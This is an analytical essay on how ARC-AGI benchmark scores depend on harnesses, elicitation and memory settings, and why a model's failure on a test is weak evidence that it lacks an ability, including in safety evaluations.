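Poetiq's result is the most useful one for separating practice from reasoning. In Poetiq's harness (the software around a model), the model repeatedly improves a solution in response to feedback, a process ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, at $0.81 per task, and 54% with the harness, at about $31 per task. Poetiq reported a similar score for Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly twice the cost.

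Gemini's weights were the same in both cases, so the additional 23 points came from more computation and the way Poetiq organised it, not from extra training on puzzles. The developers' knowledge of ARC may explain some of the gain, since ARC Prize describes the current harnesses as domain-specific. ARC Prize also says they work only if the underlying model already knows enough about the domain.

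The scores of 2026 are harder to interpret. Memorised ARC-AGI-1 tasks can't explain them, because the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks are different and need longer chains of rules. But ARC-AGI-2 also has public tasks, and by 2026 developers had had more than a year to train on them and generate more. In December 2025, when the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize already believed that overfitting on knowledge was affecting both versions. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this overfitting contributed to the rise above 90%.

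The recovery doesn't show what o3-preview could do, because later models achieved it. But it does rule out one explanation of the collapse, that reasoning models can apply only one stock rule at a time. The low scores of early 2025, like GPT-4's before them, were a poor guide to what this kind of system could do 15 months later.

### The offline contests of 2025 and 2026

Because the annual contests run offline, the private tasks never reach an AI company. According to ARC Prize, entrants are also limited to $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. A high score in these contests therefore can't come from leaked tasks or a huge budget.

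In 2025 the best of 1,455 teams, NVARC, scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. NVARC started from the ARChitects' winning entry of 2024, which had scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and improved it largely by generating a lot of artificial training data. It also added components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, so the extra data wasn't the only change. Still, this is the clearest sign that training on similar puzzles can raise a score on hidden ones, at least from 2.5% to about 24%.

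A year later the winning score was 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the foundation released the results on 4 December and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, took first place. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and confirms that it comes from the hidden part of the test. Three other teams also passed 85%, the level at which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had offered a $150,000 bonus. The best commercial score had risen from 54% to 95.8% over roughly the same period, so a small offline system now scored nearly as high as the largest models.

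Some good results did not require a large model, or even a neural network. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored by itself a year before. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program search with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in 30 seconds of processor time each. Combined with NVARC's entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks were evidently much harder to solve by search than the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, about half of which the pooled programs of 2020 had solved. But a score of about 30% on ARC-AGI-2 does not require general reasoning, just as 45% on ARC-AGI-1 did not.

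These narrow systems have scored well below Chen's 91.25%, but the rules required the winners to publish their code, so researchers can run an experiment that outsiders can't run on Gemini or GPT-6.2. They can remove any ARC-like puzzles from a winning system's training, run it again on tasks it hasn't seen, and measure how far the score falls.

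## Do high-scoring models find the rules that people find?

A system can solve a puzzle it has never seen with a rule the puzzle's author did not intend. ARC scoring can't detect this, because it checks only the final grid. Sceptics who accept the high scores can therefore still argue that the models lack the abstractions the puzzles were meant to test. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure.

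In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues examined this argument by asking models to state their rules as well as produce grids. The group includes Melanie Mitchell, who had worked on both ConceptARC studies of 2023. They gave o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 test grids of ConceptARC, once as digits and once as pictures. In some runs the models could also write and run Python code. The human results came from the 2023 participants, who had seen pictures and explained their answers in writing. The table shows the percentage of grids each solver got right with one guess.

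| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3 | 67.9 | 6.7 | 18.1 |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

At medium effort, o3 did slightly better with text than people did with pictures. The human score is below the 91% reported in 2023 because that figure was based on three guesses. Claude's 60.2% would have been 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids written in the wrong format.

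### How often the rules matched

The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses something else, and an incorrect rule fails on at least one example. For the models' text runs with Python at medium effort, and for people, the right grids came with these rules:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
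|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of the explanations. It would be 9% if the unclassified rules were like the rest, and 26% if none of them were intended. The higher figure is unlikely, since people who write unclear explanations may still have understood the puzzle. But the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

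The rules the models stated are reasonable evidence of how they reached their answers, though a model may state a rule it did not use. In this study, o3's rule matched the grid it produced in 98% of the text cases, whether or not that grid was right, and the other two models' rules matched theirs in more than 92%.

Classifying the rules took some judgement. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85%. The models' rules also varied between runs, so a model that gives an unintended rule on one run may well find the intended one on the next. In three runs on 48 test grids, each model's rule fell into the same class every time on only about 55% of the grids, although the overall share of rules in each class was stable.

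### A shortcut that fits every example

In one ConceptARC task, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead looked for the colours that appear least often, sorted their digit codes, and chose the second lowest, or the only one if there was just one. These invented grids show how such a rule can fit:

```
             Input          Output

Example 1    2 5 8          5
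Example 2    1 1 4 7 7      4
Test         6 3 9          ?
```

In the first example, every colour appears once, and 5 is both the second-lowest code and the middle cell. In the second, 4 is the only colour that appears just once, and it is also in the middle. The two rules give different answers on the test grid, where the middle cell is 3 but the second-lowest code is 6. If the test grid had been 3 6 9, both rules would have given 6. On the real task, Claude's rule happened to give the same output as the intended rule, so its answer counted as correct.

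Claude's rule fits all the examples, so it is debatable whether it was an error. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning on his website, objected that the puzzles expect solvers to discern the author's intent. Beger and colleagues call such rules unintended rather than incorrect. They also acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours, but nobody has tested this.

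There are still good reasons to prefer the intended rule, "take the middle cell". It is much simpler. The digits are also arbitrary labels for colours, and a person who sees magenta, green and brown has no reason to put them in order. Swapping the codes 5 and 8 throughout the first example would break Claude's rule but not the middle-cell rule. Although Claude's rule was a legitimate guess about the digits, it described the colour puzzle poorly.

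Shortcuts also tend to fail on the test grid. The study's percentages imply the following counts for the text runs with Python:

| Model | Intended rules | Of these, right grids | Unintended rules | Of these, right grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 275 | 264 (96%) | 137 | 76 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 221 | 210 (95%) | 105 | 57 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 276 | 212 (77%) | 70 | 25 (36%) |

When o3 stated an intended rule, its answer was nearly always right, but its answers from unintended rules were right only about half the time. This may be partly because models resort to shortcuts on harder puzzles. Claude found the intended rule as often as o3 did, although o3 scored about 20 points higher. Claude more often found the rule and then produced the wrong grid, and o3 got more right answers from shortcuts.

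Longer reasoning did not help o3 find many more intended rules. Without Python, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium increased the number of correct output grids from 328 to 370. Intended rules rose only from about 257 to 262, while unintended rules rose from about 99 to 136. These are single runs, but they suggest that the extra reasoning mostly helped o3 find some rule that fitted the examples, not necessarily the intended one. Access to Python had no consistent effect on o3's results when the tasks were given as text.

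If models rely on the digits, replacing them with symbols should lower scores. In a preliminary test, the same researchers replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, and so on. GPT-5.2's scores on the public ARC evaluation tasks fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 they fell from about 23% to 15%. The researchers attributed the drop to training on ARC tasks written as digits, though symbols may be harder to read for other reasons. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four-fifths of its ARC score, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

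### Do newer models change the finding?

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts. It combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it might draw a hollow rectangle surrounded by red cells, select the objects inside it and turn them green. They generated 100 tasks per concept, checked all 1,600 by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each task has three examples and ten test grids, so a shortcut that works on one grid by luck is much less likely to work on all of them.

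Of the eight reasoning models tested, all with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, solving 63.5% of the test grids, followed by Google's Gemma-4-31B with 58.0% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4%. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids for "center" and 73% for "above and below", but only 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". The eight models averaged 31% on the new tasks and 54% on the original ConceptARC. Earlier exposure to the original tasks may explain part of that gap, but the new tasks may also be harder. Counting tasks, for instance, now require the solver to draw the count as stripes over the input grid.

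Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.2%. If it understood each task either fully or not at all, both figures would be about 63%. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of tasks. The actual results lie between these two cases, which suggests that the model reliably grasped some rules but grasped many others only partially or inconsistently. It answered each test grid separately, so it may have inferred a different rule each time or made mistakes in applying the same one. Faulty tasks are unlikely to be the main cause, because in 69% of the tasks at least one model had solved each of the ten grids.

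Three examples may also be too few for some systems. VARC, the small image-based network, solved all ten grids in 2% of the tasks when it trained on three examples per task, and in 58% when it trained on 24.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read the third example of each task, and compared the patterns for different tasks. Tasks that shared an action, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar patterns than tasks with different actions 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For tasks that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. When the researchers compared tasks with visually similar grids, the figure for actions fell only to 71.6%.

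The model therefore represents something more abstract than the appearance of the grids, though not mainly the concepts that ConceptARC's designers chose. This is evidence against the view that the model uses only superficial patterns, but the evidence is correlational. Nobody has shown that the model uses these more abstract representations to produce its answers.

*ConceptARC at Scale* doesn't directly retest the 2025 finding, because it doesn't classify the models' stated rules or compare them with people's. *PotARCin*, from Mitchell's group, comes closer and covers stronger models. For each of ARC's 400 training tasks, models had to do five things besides solving the usual test grid:

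- write a program for the rule
- judge whether each of five new grid pairs followed it
- create a new example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The group also wrote 50 new puzzles to test models on unfamiliar material.

| Model | Right grid | Working program | All five tests | Right grid, new puzzles | All five tests, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
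| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |

The program is the most direct check on the rule, because it has to work on many newly generated grids. The models wrote a working program 10 to 21 percentage points less often than they produced the right grid. Passing all five tests is harder partly because each one is another chance to fail. A solver with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time.

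Models sometimes failed even after writing a program that solved all of a task's original grids. GPT-5.4 wrote such a program 639 times over two runs, but it then failed to create a valid new example in 113 of those cases and to work backwards in 80. A person who understood a rule well enough to program it would probably do better, but the study has no formal human results to confirm this. The models also ran at low effort, and longer reasoning might raise their scores further, since Claude passed all five tests on only 21.8% of the training tasks with its reasoning turned off.

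Models from early 2026 can therefore still give the right grid without having a rule that works elsewhere. Nobody has published a classification of the rules used by the models that now score 98.5% on ARC.

### Were the failures about reading or reasoning?

A rival explanation is that low scores understate what models can do, because many wrong answers come from misreading or miswriting a grid. Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, based this view on his finding that models' success depended heavily on grid size while people's hardly did. Larger grids can lower scores even when the rule is no harder. A model that handles each cell correctly 99.9% of the time will get a 9-cell grid entirely right 99% of the time but a 900-cell grid only 41% of the time.

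He repeated a comparison he had heard, that giving a language model a two-dimensional puzzle as text is like asking a person to reason in four dimensions. But he also asked whether the benchmark or the model is at fault, since a generally intelligent system should be able to handle an awkward format.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning in models that receive images. A model first described each image separately, so the descriptions could not reveal what the examples had in common. It then tried to solve the puzzle using the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-like puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. Descriptions written by the stronger o1 raised it to 32%.

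The researchers traced about 80% of failures across three sets of puzzles to perception. That figure probably overstates the importance of perception, because they attributed each failure to its earliest mistake. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o's descriptions reduced failures that began with misreading from 39 to 24, but failures of reasoning rose from 5 to 13. So some of the puzzles that the model had misread were still too hard for it once it read them properly. The experiments used images and mostly older models, so they don't show that perception causes 80% of failures when ARC puzzles are given as text.

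In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) used ARC itself and tested finding a rule separately from applying it. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42.5% of the tasks when it worked out the rules from text and 45.5% when it worked them out from images, applying them to text both times. When it applied the rules it had found from images to images instead, its score fell to 25.0%. The three-point gain could be due to chance, but the 20.5-point loss is too large for that. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that images preserve the layout that text breaks up but can blur the cells.

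On ConceptARC, accuracy alone makes the models look worse at abstraction with images than they are, though it makes them look better with text. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but got only 29.2% of the grids right. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong or put objects slightly out of place.

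*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) extends the argument to ARC-AGI-3's interactive games. Its agent used up its allowed actions when it received the screen as numbers, but needed six when given images and computed geometric relations. People needed about ten. Like the object lists that helped GPT-4 in 2023, the computed relations may have spared the agent some of the reasoning.

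Misreading explains fewer of o3's failures on the text version of ConceptARC. Of its 117 wrong grids, only 11 came with the intended rule, 61 with an unintended rule that fitted every example, and 42 with an incorrect rule. Some of the unintended and incorrect rules may have come from misreading the examples, but a rule that fits every example probably did not. About half of o3's failures on text therefore look like a wrong choice among rules that fitted. Claude gave the intended rule with 64 of its 216 wrong grids, so errors in carrying out the rule accounted for a much larger share of its failures.

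## What does the episode show about early verdicts from benchmarks?

A model can produce a wrong grid because it misread the input, chose the wrong rule or made a mistake in applying the right one, and it gets the same score in each case. A low score therefore shows only how one model did with one prompt, budget and number of attempts. Researchers who concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 could not abstract also had to assume that their tests had brought out the best it could do. The same dispute arose in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC, when OpenAI found that the testing software had been discarding its model's reasoning after every move.

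### From "did not" to "cannot"

The argument from a low score to a missing ability has two premises:

1. The model failed the test under certain conditions.
2. A model with the ability would have passed under those conditions.

The test result supports only the first premise. The second is a claim about elicitation, and a failure shows little if that claim is weak. Suppose that before the test a model is equally likely to have the ability or to lack it, and that a model without it never passes. If a model with the ability passes with probability e, the chance that a model has the ability despite failing is:

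```
(1 − e) / (2 − e)
```

If we initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, how much a failed test should lower that estimate depends on e, the probability that the test would elicit the ability if the model had it. If e is 95%, the estimate falls to about 5%. If e is 50%, it falls to 33%. If e is 10%, it falls only to 47%, so the failure is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

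Evaluators can't measure e directly, but they can change the conditions and see whether the same model's score changes. On ARC it changed a great deal. Turning a shape on its side could make GPT-4 fail, and a program search raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. Time limits in the testers' software would have halved o3's score at high effort if ARC Prize had counted missing answers as failures.

These gains show different things. A better prompt or a longer time limit reveals what a model could already do. Test-time training changes the weights, so it reveals what the model can quickly learn. A search through thousands of programs shows what the model can do together with a checker. "GPT-4o cannot solve half of ARC" was true when the model gave a single direct answer, but close to false when it was used with such a search. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs to state what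 help the model had.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games played on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score measures efficiency by comparing the player's actions with a human baseline, so 8% doesn't mean that a model solved 8% of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark's creators took this to show how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented data from 458 people as proof that "we do not yet have AGI."

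In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. The models often identified what an action did but failed to use that to work out how the game worked. In one game, Opus had identified by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to aim the container and then pour. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they passed a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second level, where that assumption no longer worked.

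ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models. It wrote that GPT-5.5 could often name the right idea but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July. Twenty days after ARC Prize's date for that result, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave a different explanation for part of the trouble. ARC Prize's harness had been removing information the model needed:

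| What the model had at each move | Official harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier private reasoning | Discarded after every action | Kept |
| Past moves, with brief notes | Kept until the history passed 175,000 characters | Kept |
| Older history beyond the limit | Deleted, oldest first | Replaced by a summary ("compaction") |

With the official harness, the model had to work out the game again before each action, from a list of moves without the plans behind them. With both settings on, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It spent less time reasoning before each action because it no longer had to start over.

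The 38.3% score should be compared with 13.3%. The better-known 7.8% comes from the hidden games, so comparing it with 38.3% exaggerates the effect of the settings. For the same reason, OpenAI's result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's official test.

OpenAI's finding also casts doubt on part of the May analysis. A player that forgets its reasoning after every move is likely to keep reconsidering what game it is in, as GPT-5.5 did. But nobody has published a retest of GPT-5.5 with its reasoning kept between moves. Forgetting also doesn't readily explain Opus 4.7's habit of keeping to a wrong theory, so some of the failures probably did come from the models themselves.

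### One model, two scores

In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next large model, on the hidden games with two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, uses the company's own features to preserve the reasoning and summarise long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists these scores and total costs:

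| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

This confirms, in a test the benchmark's owner ran on hidden games, what OpenAI had reported about the public ones. The weights were the same in both columns, so extra training on similar games can't explain the difference. Memory also had a larger effect than reasoning effort. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology site The Next Web. More effort helped a lot with the standard harness, perhaps because the model could use it to reconstruct what it had forgotten.

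The runs at higher effort were also cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer model calls. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and much of the coverage compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW made the same comparison but later corrected it, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. A difference in harnesses can't explain that gain, though the newer model may have had more practice on such games. One commenter on the July result had predicted that developers would build large collections of similar games, and that even a score of 100% would then prove nothing about intelligence.

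### Should the harness be neutral?

ARC Prize argues that a standard harness allows fair comparison. If each company uses its own software, a higher score may reflect better software or knowledge of the benchmark that engineers have built into it. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it wants to reduce false positives, which are results that suggest progress towards general intelligence where there is none. It therefore tries to give every test-taker, human or machine, the same procedure.

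But the same interface doesn't put test-takers in the same position. Human players could remember their thoughts between moves. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that seemed neutral had removed something they relied on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked features it had used with Claude. If it had, the models weren't tested under the same conditions.

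Chollet answered that software made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not allowed. He said general settings that any customer can use are acceptable, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". This distinction is sensible for measuring a model, because a tool that picks out likely buttons gives the model a hint about a game's goal, while a summary of old moves does not.

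Trying many settings can inflate the best score through luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and its developers test 20 equally good setups on the same 100 tasks. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW call the practice of rerunning tests under new conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing". Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on public tasks and then running the chosen setup once on hidden ones. OpenAI tested the memory settings in roughly this way in July, and ARC Prize did so in September.

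Elicitation can fail by giving a model too much software as well as too little. In June the leading entry in the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest, by a team called Tufa Labs, used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. The system deleted old messages, as the official harness did, but stored the state of the game in Python variables. The team told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had lowered its results. The third-placed entry did best with its extra components switched off.

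By December 2026 the choice of harness even changed which company's model came first. The standard scores and the first and third adapter scores below come from Faisal's report on the year's results. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 is the one in ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't name the harness but lists adapter scores for the other two:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
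|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With adapters, the three commercial models score almost the same, while the standard harness separates them by up to 31 points. The standard scores may reflect how well a model chooses what to write down, but they are a poor guide to whether it can learn a new game. Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56%, a higher score than two of the three commercial models achieved on the standard harness. According to Faisal, the first prize for a paper also went to a memory method, which gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

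### Two benchmarks without a harness dispute

Scores have risen just as fast on tests very different from ARC. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported 2.5% for the best agent. A year later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

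These cases show that a statement about "AI" made in a benchmark's first months can be out of date within two years, even if the measurement was sound. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the earlier models would have scored higher under better conditions, because the later scores came from different models and, on the exam, the later model had tools. A statement about "AI" also depends heavily on which model is taken to represent it. In the same table as Fable's 41.3%, Anthropic gives about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

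### What the low scores got right

The low scores pointed to a real weakness in language models, so the episode does not show that low scores are mostly measurement errors. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes the original corpus as having resisted most AI approaches for five years, while language models grew enormously. Companies overcame the weakness mainly by training models to reason, and better prompts played a smaller part. A researcher who had dismissed the low scores in 2023 as a matter of prompting would have missed that weakness.

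ARC-AGI-3 also exposed something real. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. The estimate comes from the company whose model was under test, but it favours the verdict that the model was still behind people. Later results point the same way. In ARC Prize's table, two models from autumn 2026 have nearly identical scores on the older puzzles but are far apart on the games:

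| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Some of the difference could come from the harness. But if 2.6% is even roughly right, learning a game by playing it requires something the static puzzles don't test.

The claims that failed were mostly about how deep or lasting a weakness was. In February 2026, *The ARC of Progress* read the lower scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization" and called interactive learning unsolved. By November the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%, and models with adapters had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto's July essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, was more careful because it separated the size of the gap from how long it would last. He wrote that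 a score of 7.8% left the model "still quite far from AGI", but also that the trend pointed to saturation by the end of the year and that reaching 50% was a question of scaffolding (the harness). Both forecasts held up.

We can't tell from this how often early verdicts are wrong in general. People retell the story of ARC because the verdict was overturned, and they rarely write about limitations that persist. A fair estimate would require collecting claims before their outcomes were known, each with a date, a test and a threshold, and counting how many still held after one, two and five years. No such count seems to exist. Without one, the overturned verdicts show that inferring inability from failure is unsafe, but not that the inference is usually wrong.

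### When a wrong "cannot" is dangerous

Before a model is released, developers and government institutes test whether it could, for example, help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A finding that it can't is a reason to release it with fewer safeguards, so if that finding is wrong, the public gets a dangerous model. A false alarm means that people lose a useful model or put up with needless restrictions, and repeated false alarms may lead officials to ignore a real danger.

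ARC Prize designed its standard harness to avoid overstating progress, and a minimal test does this by making high scores harder to get. In a safety decision, such a test is risky because it makes a dangerous ability easier to miss. Safety tests also shouldn't adopt Chollet's rule against custom software, since an attacker can build tools for one particular target. They should allow such tools, up to the skill and money that a likely attacker would have. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, although the model's official score was 30.2%. Clearing a level is a looser standard than efficiency, but an attacker would care only about succeeding.

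The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts in a short test. Someone who can run the same model 300 times and recognize a success has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level.

People may also find ways to get better performance from a model after its release. OpenAI, which knew its model best, needed 20 days and two existing settings to triple the model's score on the public games. After such a discovery, a developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights someone has downloaded. Evaluators therefore need a margin between the performance they got from a model and the level they would consider dangerous, and a wider margin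 for models with open weights.

Too much elicitation also distorts results. A harness that contains half the solution makes the model look more dangerous than it is, much as object lists from a working ARC solver made GPT-4 look better at finding rules. The evaluator has to ask whether the help would be available to someone who didn't already know the answer.

### What a claim of failure should report

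Most of the disputes over ARC would have been shorter if the first reports had given the same few facts. A claim that a model failed should state:

- the exact model, the date and the reasoning setting
- which tasks it attempted, and whether they were public
- how it received the tasks, and what the harness kept, deleted or added between steps
- the number of attempts, the cost, and how many answers were missing because of time limits or other faults
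- how the scoring worked and whether the model knew this (the models playing ARC-AGI-3 don't know how they will be scored, though wasted actions lower the result)
- how people did under the same conditions, and which people
- what else the testers tried in order to raise the score, and how much each change helped

The last item bears most directly on whether the model was unable to do the task. The failure is good evidence of a limit if a dozen serious attempts to elicit better performance moved the score by a point or two. But if the latest change doubled the score, the testers should not claim a limit, because they have not found it.

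ARC Prize already does much of this. It publishes its configurations, costs and replays, gives an explanation when it leaves out a reasoning level, and now labels ARC-AGI-3 results by harness. But it reports only a single run, so readers can't see how much a score would vary if the test were repeated. Its budget rule is also unclear in practice, because it caps a run at $10,000, yet each Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000.

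Anyone who publishes a verdict should also say which models and setups it applies to, since a result for one model doesn't cover its successors or other ways of using it. The July result could have read: "GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in one run, with a harness that discarded its reasoning after each action. We have not tested it with its reasoning kept." That would have been accurate on the day, and readers would have known which experiment to try next.
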